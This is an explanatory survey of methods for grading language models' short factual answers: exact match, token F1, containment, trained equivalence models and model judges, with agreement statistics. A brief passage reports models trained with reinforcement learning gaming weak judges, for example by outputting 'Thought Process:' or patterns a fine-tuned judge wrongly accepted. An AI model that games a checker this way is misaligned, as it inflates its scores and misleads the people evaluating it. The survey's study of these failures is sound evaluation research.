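# Grading short factual answers: exact match, token overlap and model judges

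## What a grader of short answers has to decide

Researchers test what a language model knows by asking it factual questions and counting how many it gets right. The questions usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions stored with answers that its makers take to be correct. Many older question-answering systems copied a phrase from a passage, and a computer could compare that phrase with the stored answer letter by letter. A language model writes its reply in its own words, sometimes as a full paragraph, so a person or a program has to decide whether the reply is right. Any mistakes in these decisions carry over into the scores and rankings.

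Take the question "When was Barack Obama born?", an example from Yona, Aharoni and Geva's *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024). Suppose the stored answer is "August 4, 1961" and five models reply as follows:

- "August 4, 1961"
- "the fourth of August, 1961"
- "Barack Obama was born on August 4, 1961, in Honolulu."
- "1961"
- "August 14, 1961"

The stored answer is the reference answer, each reply is a candidate answer, and the person or program that labels a candidate correct or incorrect is the grader. A human grader passes the exact date, the paraphrase and the full sentence, fails "August 14", and probably hesitates over "1961". Simple programs have more trouble. Exact match, which accepts a candidate only if it is identical to the reference after light clean-up, fails both the paraphrase and the sentence. Counting shared words is more forgiving, but it scores the wrong date,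 which has two of the reference's three words, above "1961", which has only one.

### The problem stated formally

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the task in set notation in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let S be the set of all finite pieces of text. A question Q has a set of correct answers A_Q, a subset of S. The model produces a response R, and the grader must decide whether R is a member of A_Q. This assumes that every response is either right or wrong, but "1961" is hard to place in either category.

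An automatic grader rarely has all of A_Q. It usually has the question, the response, and either one member of the set, a, or a short list of members. Most graders therefore decide instead whether R is equivalent to a, given Q. If the reference is correct, any response equivalent to it is also correct. But a response that matches no reference is certain to be wrong only if every correct answer is equivalent to a reference on the list, which is often not the case. For example, "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two good answers, "Chicago" and the name of the law firm where they both worked. These are not paraphrases of each other, so a grader that has only one of them will mark the other wrong, even if it is good at recognizing paraphrases.

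Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) show in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* that a list of reference answers can leave out many correct ones. They collected the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-open, a standard benchmark, and judged them by hand. In 493 question-answer pairs, the answer was right but matched no reference. About half of these (50.3%) gave the reference's meaning in other words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 20.6% came from list-style questions, like one on strict nature reserves in the Philippines for which the references list six places and miss others. In 15.0%, the answer and the reference differed in level of detail, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the 50th star was added to the American flag. The remaining 14% or so came from ambiguous questions and wrong references.

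Longer lists help less than one might expect. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, started from a case in which a system named "Tim Cook" as Apple's chief executive and lost the point because the only reference was "Timothy Donald Cook". They took alternative names from Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and things, and raised the average number of references per question in Natural Questions from 1.74 to 13.04. The exact-match score of their baseline system went from 34.9 to 36.4. Seven times as many references bought a point and a half. (On TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are named entities, the gain was 4.8 points.)

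Aliases can also be wrong for a particular question. One question asked which French city a torch relay started in, and the database listed "France" as another name for "Paris". Si and colleagues note that if nobody checks the added aliases, the list could grow to include every possible string, which would give every system full marks.

### Where the set of correct answers ends

Even if researchers could list every possible answer, they would disagree about which ones to accept as correct. Yona and colleagues count "1961" as a correct but less informative answer to when Obama was born. They replace the single set of correct answers with an ordered series of sets, with the most specific answers in A_1, coarser ones in A_2, and so on. A match at any level counts as accurate. Informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the finest level at which the candidate matches and λ sets how quickly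 the credit falls. They argue that a model which answers "1961" knows something about Obama's birth, so a rule that treats this answer like a wrong date underestimates the model.

Most grading instructions are stricter. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues told their human graders to mark "December" incorrect if the reference was "December 20". The correctness rules of *CFMatch* (2024) also reject answers that are too general. Chandak and colleagues require a response to carry at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" is acceptable when the reference is "dog", but not the reverse. The grading prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026) gives no credit for broader or narrower answers, so, read literally, it would reject "Labrador" too. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) adds a separate label, "partially correct", for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail,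 and gives the example of "25" in place of "24.8". The answer "1961" can therefore be marked right or wrong depending on the instructions, even if the grader makes no mistake.

One solution is to write better questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions that were each required to have a single indisputable answer. Question writers had to ask "which city" or "what year" instead of "where" or "when". A second person answered every question independently, and the researchers dropped those on which the two people disagreed. They still estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. One faulty question was about the year in which a fair exhibited John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the fair had shown the car in both 2014 and 2015.

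### Two kinds of mistake

A grader commits a false acceptance when it labels a wrong answer correct, and a false rejection when it labels a correct answer wrong. Both terms need a standard of what is truly correct, which researchers normally take from human graders. That standard depends on what the humans were asked to check. EVOUNA, a collection of system answers with human labels, records whether each answer agrees with the references. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had annotators look up the facts instead, and estimated that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect were right.

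False acceptances raise a model's score and false rejections lower it, and graders differ sharply in which error they make. In a pilot by Feng and colleagues with 115 correct and 26 wrong answers, exact match rejected 48 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Containment, which accepts a candidate if a reference appears anywhere inside it, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. BEM, a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers, mostly makes false acceptances. On a later sample, it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.395 out of 1, compared with 0.010 for exact match.

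A single accuracy figure for the grader doesn't show any of this. It also depends on how many of the answers were right, because the more common class counts for more in the average. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from safety testing, where the grader looks for responses that break a rule. Of 1,000 responses, 8.3% broke one. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because harmless responses outnumber violations eleven to one.

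Their remedy is to measure each class separately. For short answers, sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, and it prefers Judge A, by 0.81 to 0.75. The reason for caring about this average is that a grader shrinks the true gap between two models by a fixed factor:

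measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The formula holds only if the grader's error rates are the same for every model, and they may not be. Gemma 2B, a small judge that Thakur and colleagues tested, scored one model 17 points higher than humans did and another 15 points lower.

### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Most studies of graders report how often the grader and a human give the same label. Percent agreement is

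P_o = (answers both accept + answers both reject) / all answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and humans accept 80 of them. A judge accepts those 80 and also 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The judge and the humans agree on 80 + 8 = 88 answers, so agreement is 88%, even though the judge accepted 60% of the wrong answers and gave the model a score of 92 instead of 80. A program that accepted every answer would have reached 80% agreement.

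Cohen's κ and Scott's π try to take out the agreement that would arise by luck. Both have the form

(P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_e is the agreement one would expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They differ in how they compute P_e. If humans accept a share p of the answers and the grader accepts a share q, then

for κ: P_e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

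for π: P_e = m² + (1 − m)², where m = (p + q) / 2

In the example, p is 0.80 and q is 0.92, so m is 0.86. The chance term for π is 0.7396 + 0.0196 = 0.7592, so π = (0.88 − 0.7592) / (1 − 0.7592), or about 0.50. The chance term for κ is 0.752, so κ is about 0.52.

κ and π differ only slightly here. The chance term in κ is lower by (p − q)²/2, where p and q are the shares of answers that the grader and the humans accept, so κ is higher than π when the grader accepts far more or far fewer answers than humans do. Thakur and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues both object to that increase and report π, because a test of the grader should catch a difference in acceptance rates.

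The table sets the lenient judge beside an equally inaccurate strict one and the program that accepts everything.

| Grader | Correct accepted (of 80) | Wrong accepted (of 20) | Model's score | Agreement | κ | π | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 80 | 12 | 92 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Strict judge | 68 | 0 | 68 | 88% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.50 |

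The lenient and strict judges have the same percent agreement, but the scores they give the same model differ by 24 points. The strict judge has a better π, but π does not show in which direction either judge errs, and the strict judge's score is no closer to 80.

Real judges behave like the lenient one. Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3 8B grade answers to TriviaQA questions. Its average agreement with humans was well above 80%, but its π was only 0.59. It gave the 7B chat version of Llama 2, one of the models under test, a score of 73.25, while humans gave it 56.00.

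Collot and colleagues think κ and π are unsuitable. They argue that such measures describe how consistently two people label the same items, and that there is no reason to correct for chance once the truth is known. They also point out that both measures change with the proportion of correct answers. For example, if the lenient judge kept the same error rates on a test where only half the answers were correct, its π would drop from 0.50 to 0.34, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.70.

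The objection about a known truth is weaker for factual questions because human graders disagree on them too. The annotators who checked facts for Feng and colleagues agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.74. The objection about the mix of answers seems right, and the simplest way to address it is to publish the two error rates and the share of correct answers. Every other figure in the table can be calculated from those three numbers.

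### The rival views

Some researchers would keep string rules, which need little compute and give the same result every time. Thakur and colleagues found that containment, despite its false rejections, ranked nine models almost exactly as humans did. *CFMatch* is based on the view that a small classifier, trained on examples of equivalent and non-equivalent answers, can correct most of the errors string rules make. Chandak and colleagues favour answer matching, in which a general language model is given the question, the reference and the candidate and compares the two answers. Feng and colleagues see the reference itself as the weak point and would have the grader consult independent evidence whenever a candidate fails to match it. Multiple choice avoids the problem by showing the model a few options, one of which is correct, so grading needs no judgement. Its critics reply that picking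 an answer from a list is a different and easier task than producing one.

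## The case for string rules: exact match, containment and token F1

A string rule compares the characters or words of a candidate answer with those of a reference answer, without interpreting their meaning. Such rules are much older than language models. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, trace token F1 back to Qanda, a question-answering system from 1999. Most current versions copy the scoring script of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system answers a question by copying a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. The script is still used, even though that kind of system no longer is. *BOS Summary* (November 2026) follows it, and *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) grades answers to TriviaQA by exact match and token F1, without a model judge.

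### The rules step by step

All three rules begin by cleaning the reference and the candidate in the same way. The SQuAD script

1. changes every letter to lower case,
2. deletes punctuation,
3. deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and
4. reduces every run of spaces to a single space.

"September 8, 2010" becomes "september 8 2010". Let a be the cleaned reference and c the cleaned candidate. Exact match requires c and a to be identical, and containment requires only that a appear somewhere inside c. Token F1 splits both strings into words, or tokens, and counts the number m that they share. (A word that occurs twice in both strings counts twice.) Precision is the share of the candidate's words that the reference also has, m / |c|. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the candidate also has, m / |a|. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

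F1 = 2m / (|a| + |c|)

where |a| and |c| are the numbers of words in each string. If a dataset lists several references, the program tries each one and keeps the best result. Exact match and containment return a verdict. F1 returns a number between 0 and 1, which researchers either average over all the questions or turn into a verdict with a cut-off such as 0.5.

| Reference | Candidate | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
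|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2010 | 8 September 2010 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1995 | Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1995 | Michael Jordan did not return to the NBA in 1995 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| September 8, 2010 | September 9, 2010 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The candidate "8 September 2010" has the same three words as its reference in a different order, so F1 gives it full marks, while exact match and containment reject it. The sentence about Jordan's return is correct, but its F1 is only 2 × 1 / (1 + 7) = 0.25, because it has seven words after "the" is removed and only one of them is in the reference. Containment accepts that sentence because it includes "1995", but it also accepts the sentence that denies the answer is 1995, for the same reason. It would also accept "1993, 1994 or 1995".

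F1 penalizes full sentences, even correct ones. The correct sentence about Jordan scores only 0.25, while the wrong date in the last row scores 0.67. A candidate of n words that includes a whole reference of r words scores 2r / (r + n), which drops below 0.5 when n is greater than 3r. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a one-word reference, an answer can therefore pass only if it has three words or fewer. A lower cut-off accepts more sentences, but also more wrong answers that happen to share words with the reference. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tried cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.8 on the answers of eight language models. The average correlation with human labels was 0.45 at the lowest cut-off and 0.24 at the highest, so no setting worked well.

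Two papers that report "exact match" or "F1" may compute it differently. *CollabFlow* (2026) counts repeated words, as the SQuAD script does, but *FlowSteer* (2026) counts each distinct word once and keeps the hyphens in compound words. For the reference "New York" and the candidate "New York, New York", F1 is 0.67 by the first method and 1 by the second. *Rank4Gen* (2026) averages the scores across references instead of taking the highest, so a candidate identical to only one of two references scores 0.5 on exact match.

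Cleaning the text before comparison can also cause grading errors. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, inherited a step that deletes English articles. This step shortens "vitamin A" to "vitamin", so exact match accepts "vitamin" as an answer. Of the benchmark's 911 references, 67 contain a standalone "a", and its developers plan to drop the step. Deleting all punctuation also removes decimal points, which makes "24.8" and "248" identical.

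### What string rules do well

String rules have advantages besides their low cost. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tests nine models on decisions about cancer treatment, defends fixed scoring rules over a model judge. Running the scorer again on the same outputs gives identical verdicts, so results from different papers stay comparable even if the available judge models have changed. No model grades itself or a competitor. If a clinician disagrees with a verdict, the researchers can trace it to the field or threshold responsible. The scorer in that test checks the fields of a structured answer, not a free sentence, but all of these points apply equally to exact match.

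A confident tone or a long explanation also cannot make a wrong answer pass exact match. The best evidence that this matters comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward whenever an automatic checker passes its answer, and so tends to learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such checkers. In one study, judges were given "answers" that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama 3 70B passed 80.6% of them on average, and GPT-4o passed 14.6%. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which exact match would have rejected. Containment is less safe, because a model can pass by listing every plausible answer.

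The strongest argument for exact match is that it rarely accepts a wrong answer, as in Feng and colleagues' pilot. Checkers for mathematics show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on maths problems. The checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, but more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge on the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

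Maths checkers have many hand-written rules for equivalent expressions, so plain exact match on sentences will reject more correct answers than these figures suggest. But it errs in the same direction, which makes its scores easy to interpret. If the references are right and the cleaning has not erased anything important, a model's exact-match score is a lower bound on its accuracy, whereas a score from a model judge could be too high or too low. Looser rules can accept wrong answers, however. Gupta and Joshi mention a maths checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

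The number of correct answers that exact match rejects depends on how the models write. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared a judge with exact matching of option letters on a multiple-choice test for models that read images. The two methods agreed on every item for two open models, but disagreed 229 times about GPT-5 nano, which answered in prose on 10% of the items. For models that reliably give a bare answer, a judge would have added cost without changing the grades.

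### What word overlap misses

Bulian and colleagues collected human ratings of answers to SQuAD questions and used them to list the errors that exact match and F1 make. Their main criticism is that the rules don't account for which words matter. One question asks how two classes of computational problem, NP and co-NP, relate to each other, and the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The candidate "P is not equal to NP" is wrong because it is about a different pair of classes, but each string has six words and they share five, so F1 is 10/12, or 0.83. (Bulian and colleagues print 0.84.) "Napoleon" scores 0 against the reference "Napoleon's", because the cleaned strings are "napoleon" and "napoleons" and F1 counts only whole-word matches.

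A second objection is that both rules are symmetric, so swapping the reference and the candidate leaves the score unchanged. People usually welcome extra relevant detail but object when an answer leaves something out. For a question about why Warsaw has so many plant species, the reference is just "location", and one system explained that the city lies where several large floral regions meet. This is a better answer than the reference, but its F1 is 0.14, or 0.17 with articles removed. For a question about the weather in Southern California, the reference is "infrequent rain", and the candidate "rain" scores 0.67 even though it misses the point of the answer. Containment does better on this pair because it checks only whether the candidate contains the reference, so it accepts the fuller answer about Warsaw and rejects "rain".

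None of the three rules uses the question. "Secondary school" is a fine substitute for "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which types of teachers are retiring, but not if it asks who is retiring from a school. F1 is 0.8 in both cases. Sometimes a grader also needs the passage. Nikola Tesla predicted that "Queen Bees" would run the world of the future, by which he meant women. F1 between "Queen Bees" and "women" is 0, although the passage shows that the two answers agree.

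Units cause similar trouble. A sea level rise of "0.5–1.4 m" equals one of "50–140 cm", but F1 is again 0. A programmer can add a rule for metres and centimetres, but would then need others for miles, percentages, rounded populations and numbers written as words. Even the simplest cases depend on the script. Ho and colleagues report that "93.5%" failed to match the reference "93.5", although a script that deletes all punctuation, including the percent sign, would have accepted it.

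Scores also depend on how many references a dataset has. Bulian and colleagues scored the answers of three systems twice, first with one reference per question and then with all the references, about three on average. The F1 of the best system, Luke, rose from 87.3 to 95.0 although its answers had not changed. A difference in F1 between two benchmarks may therefore reflect the number of references more than the quality of the systems. Comparisons within one benchmark are less affected. The three systems gained between 7.5 and 7.7 points each, and their order stayed the same.

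The last objection is that F1 is a poor measure of how nearly right an answer is. Bulian and colleagues found a sizeable share of acceptable answers at every level of F1 above zero, so an answer that scores 0.6 is not necessarily twice as good as one that scores 0.3.

All this had a limited effect on the total scores of the systems they tested. With the full set of references, F1 was about two points below the human count, and exact match was between 7 and 12 points below. These systems copied phrases from the same passage as the annotators, so their wording could not differ much from the references.

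### Failures to extract and failures to match

When a language model explains its reasoning, a program also has to find the answer in the response before comparing it with a reference. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured failures at both steps for 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks, as background to a small trained grader. The researchers asked each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and used a regular expression (a search pattern) to extract the text after those words. Extraction fails if the pattern finds nothing, and matching fails if the pattern finds a correct answer but the comparison rejects it. To decide which answers were correct, they used a large language model that saw the references and agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 answers.

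The comparison rule varied with the task. Multiple-choice questions used exact match, and maths problems used Math-Verify, a rule-based checker. The remaining four tasks used ROUGE-L. They were context extraction tasks, in which the model has to quote the part of a passage that answers the question. As *LitSeg* (2026) defines it, ROUGE-L is calculated like token F1, but it replaces the count of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both strings in the same order, with gaps allowed. It penalises long answers as much as F1 does, but it also penalises differences in word order. "8 September 2010" and "September 8, 2010" have a common subsequence of only two words, so their ROUGE-L is 0.67, while their token F1 is 1.

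The table gives the percentage-point difference between each model's score under the rules and its score under the true labels, split by cause. The last column is the average change in the model's rank among the 36 models.

| Model and task | Total change | From extraction | From matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, maths | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, context extraction | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | up 6.5 |
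| Gemma 3 27B, context extraction | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |

Llama 3 70B misformatted more than 60% of its maths answers. On the MATH benchmark, no answer could be extracted with the pattern from 92% of its responses, and its measured accuracy was 73 points too low. Gemma 3 27B followed the format on every context-extraction question but still lost 28.7 points, all at the matching stage. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute losses of this kind mostly to wordy answers, as one would expect from how ROUGE-L is calculated.

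The multiple-choice result is the most surprising, since the reference is a single letter, which a model can hardly paraphrase. Qwen 3 32B fell about 18 places, while Gemma 3 4B, a model an eighth of its size, rose six. One possible cause is that models wrote out the text of an option instead of its letter, a mismatch that *General-Reasoner* (2025) describes in its comparison of graders.

These shifts weaken the common defence that strict rules lower every model's score by about the same amount and leave the ranking intact. The defence holds up better for context extraction, where thirteen models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families lost between 12 and 31 points but none moved more than about seven places. The defence fails when one model has a habit that loses it points under the rule and that similarly ranked models do not share, and a researcher cannot see this from the scores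 alone.

Containment can search the whole response, so it would accept some correct answers that the extraction step misses because they lack "Final answer:". It would still reject one example from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. Llama 3 1B was asked what "the ISA" is, and the reference is "Identity Structure Analysis (ISA)". The model began "The ISA, or Identity Structure Analysis", which is correct but fails containment because the words are in a different order.

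Another option is to make the models reply with only the answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried this, and it made the answers worse. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, average accuracy across the models was 66.0% when they had to give only the final answer in the exact format, 71.0% when they could reason first, and 82.4% with no required format. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 43.1% with the strict format and 73.6% in both other settings. Following a format is a useful skill, but a test of knowledge or reasoning should not depend on it this heavily.

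### Exact match first, a judge on the misses

Exact match makes nearly all its mistakes by rejecting correct answers, so a grader can trust it when it accepts and ask a model judge when it rejects. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) grade two search benchmarks this way in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*. If the extracted answer matches a reference, it is marked correct without calling the judge. Otherwise, GPT-5.6 Luna receives the question, the references and the response, and decides whether the answer means the same thing as a reference. For a third benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, they send every answer straight to the judge because the responses are long and free-form.

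The cascade's sensitivity is

s + (1 − s) × j

where s is the share of correct answers that exact match accepts and j is the share of the remaining ones that the judge accepts. In Feng and colleagues' pilot, exact match accepted 67 of 115 correct answers, so s is 0.58. A judge that accepted 90% of the other 48 would raise the total to 0.96. It would have to read 74 of the 141 answers, counting the 26 wrong ones, so the first pass would save almost half the calls.

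Two studies suggest that calling a model judge only on answers that fail the string rule loses little or nothing compared with judging every answer. Ho and colleagues scored four datasets both ways, found only minimal differences, and recommend calling the judge only on misses. Huang and colleagues used a small model to recheck answers that a rule-based maths checker had rejected. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. The combination also did better than small judges alone, which sometimes rejected an obvious match after unnecessary reasoning.

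The judge has to check every response that the string rules mark wrong, not just those from which the program could not extract an answer. On context extraction tasks, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that string rules agreed with the true labels on 73.0% of answers. Calling their trained grader only after an extraction failure raised this to 75.2%, while using it on every answer raised it to 89.2%. Most of the errors on those tasks came from matching, so they never reached the grader when it was called only after extraction failures.

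The work saved by the first pass depends on the models and the questions. In Ho and colleagues' study, Gemma 2 27B matched a reference exactly on 58.6% of one dataset, leaving about two in five answers for the judge. Mixtral 8x7B matched on only 7.1% of HotpotQA, so the judge would have to grade nearly every answer. *General-Reasoner* ran a rule-based checker on 50,000 answers that the model Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted. The checker accepted 22.2% of them and did worst on lists and ordinary text.

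The cascade also loses some of exact match's protection against accepting wrong answers. Putting exact match first protects correct answers from an erratic judge, but wrong answers almost never match a reference, so nearly all of them reach the judge, which may accept them. Huang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model using rules followed by a judge they had fine-tuned for the task. The model learned to produce patterns that the judge accepted as correct, and its rewards rose above what its answers deserved.

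## The case for a small trained equivalence model

A grader can judge meaning without being a large language model. It is given the reference answer, so it doesn't need to know when Obama was born, only whether one short text can replace another. Bulian and colleagues argue that this is much easier than answering the question. They note that question answering is NP-complete under some assumptions, meaning it has no known fast general solution, while checking a candidate against a known answer is far simpler. This argument is loose, because worst-case complexity results have little bearing on ordinary trivia questions. But the claim is easy to test. If comparing answers is easy, a small classifier should be able to learn to do it from a few thousand examples.

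### A definition of answer equivalence

Bulian and colleagues first had to define what the classifier should learn. On their definition, a candidate is a good answer in place of a reference if, given the question and the passage,

1. it has all the relevant information in the reference, and possibly more, and
2. it adds nothing misleading and no excessive padding.

Answer equivalence, despite its name, isn't symmetric. One question asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency. The reference answer was "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted a candidate that also mentioned immunosuppressive medication. If the longer answer were the reference, "HIV/AIDS" alone would omit the medication.

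The raters saw the question, the passage and both answers, and answered up to four yes/no questions:

1. Is the candidate a completely different answer?
2. Would it tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

The rating ended if a rater answered yes to either of the first two questions, with the pair counted as not equivalent after a yes to the first and equivalent after a yes to the second. The last two questions recorded why a related answer fell short. In an earlier version, raters only had to say whether one answer could replace the other, but they were often confused about the details, so the researchers wrote the definition into the question. They also left out the word "equivalent" because people interpret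 it differently.

To get realistic candidates, the researchers split SQuAD's training questions into five parts and trained five copies of a question-answering model, each on four of the parts. Each copy answered the questions it hadn't seen. Three other systems, BiDAF, XLNet and Luke, answered the development questions. After removing answers identical to a reference, the researchers had 17,655 pairs and collected 23,260 ratings of them. When several people rated the same pair, they all agreed more than 88% of the time. Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.84.

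The raters judged 55% of these non-identical pairs equivalent. The share was 56% for XLNet and 54% for Luke, but 32% for BiDAF, the weakest system. An answer that exact match marks wrong is therefore more likely to be right if it came from a better system.

Nearly all of the completely different answers shared no words with the reference, so token F1 catches most of them. It is less reliable when an answer partly overlaps with the reference, because every score in that range includes both equivalent and non-equivalent answers.

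### BEM

Bulian and colleagues used 9,090 of the rated pairs to train BEM (BERT matching), which is based on a 110-million-parameter version of BERT. BERT is a language model from 2018 that processes a whole text at once and classifies it instead of writing a continuation. BEM takes the question, the reference and the candidate, and returns a probability that the candidate is equivalent to the reference. Training took one pass through the data and less than five minutes on a Google TPU v2 chip.

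The table gives each method's agreement with the raters on 5,831 test pairs.

| Grader | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% |
| Token F1, cut-off 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Token F1, cut-off tuned on the training pairs | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% |
| BEM, made symmetric | 84.6% |

Exact match rejects every pair in this set, so its 54.7% accuracy is the share of pairs that the raters rejected. The fairest comparison for BEM is F1 with a tuned cut-off of 0.2, which BEM beats by about seven points. BEM lost five points when the researchers made it ignore which answer was the reference, which supports the asymmetric definition.

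Showing BEM the question along with the two answers raised its accuracy on XLNet's answers slightly, from 89.3% to 90.7%. Adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%. The researchers estimate that only 2–3% of pairs need a close look at the passage, which is long and mostly irrelevant to the comparison.

BEM also gave better estimates of overall scores. Its scores for BiDAF, XLNet and Luke were all within 1.4 points of the human ratings, which were 83.3, 96.7 and 96.8. It was also less dependent on long reference lists. Using one reference instead of all of them lowered Luke's BEM score by about four points, roughly half the drop under F1. But a more accurate grader can still exaggerate a small difference. Luke scored a full point higher than XLNet under BEM, but only 0.1 points higher in the human ratings.

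A grader like this can also shorten the lists produced by systems that return enough answers to include a correct one with a chosen probability. For a 90% guarantee on SQuAD, Luke's lists averaged 11.3 answers per question when only the recorded references counted as correct. The average fell to 6.9 when F1 was used to accept other answers as well, and to 4.3 when BEM was used, the same as with human ratings.

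### Rules from quiz competitions

BEM gives no reason for a verdict. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, tried to make a grader that is both smaller and easier to inspect, using the written rules of people who judge answers for a living. They drew on National Academic Quiz Tournaments, which runs quizzes for schools and adults, the television show *Jeopardy!* and EfficientQA, a research competition. To choose the rules, they studied 200 pairs on which BEM and human raters disagreed. They dropped anything that applied only to spoken answers, such as rules on mispronunciation. Seven rules remained:

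| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Accept well-known aliases | "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" passes |
| Require exact dates and numbers, unless the question asks for an approximation | "18 feet" for "16–20 feet" fails |
| Accept less detail if the essential part is there | "Alexander Fleming" for "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" passes |
| Accept more detail if it contradicts nothing | "Sep 2, 1945" for "1945" passes |
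| Require the same meaning, however many words overlap | "A rock" for "a boulder" fails |
| Reject irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions | "Paris is the largest city in France" fails when the question asks for the capital |
| Accept correct answers missing from the list | "2022" for "2015, 2017" passes when the question asks when the Golden State Warriors won the championship |

PEDANTS, the grader built on these rules, first uses two small classifiers to estimate the type of question (who, why, how, what, when, where or which) and the rule that applies. A third classifier then combines those estimates with token F1, precision, recall and TF-IDF, a text representation that gives rare words more weight. All three use logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get a total z and converts it to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z).

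The extra features let PEDANTS judge answers differently even when their F1 scores are equal. "Joseph Biden" and "Joe Biden" share one of two words, so their F1 is 0.5, the same as for "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". PEDANTS accepts the name because the question asks "who" and the alias rule applies, but rejects the year because the question asks "when" and dates must be exact. The features do not help with the championship rule, because comparing "2022" with "2015, 2017" cannot show that the team won again in 2022, and PEDANTS does not look up facts.

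For training, Li and colleagues combined the 9,090 pairs used for BEM with 3,989 that GPT-4 generated from handwritten examples. GPT-4 often got numbers wrong, for instance by treating "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent. The researchers checked 300 of its examples by hand, mostly ones about numbers, and changed 180 verdicts and threw out 65 examples.

They then tested the graders on eight datasets, mostly with answers that exact match had rejected and people had judged. GPT-4 did best overall, and PEDANTS was second best at ranking models in the right order. A matcher built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, did better than PEDANTS on longer answers and worse on short ones.

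The two kinds of small grader also make different mistakes. PEDANTS has a limited vocabulary, so it can't match "cold" with "chilly" if those words weren't in its training data. Neural matchers recognise related words but often treat them as interchangeable, as with "king" and "queen" or "left" and "right". This is a serious weakness in a grader of facts, because a wrong answer is often closely related to the right one.

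### BERT-as-a-Judge

The most ambitious version of the idea is BERT-as-a-Judge, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues released in April 2026 along with their study of string rules. It uses about a hundred times as many training examples as BEM and a newer encoder (a model that reads text the way BERT does), EuroBERT, which has 210 million parameters.

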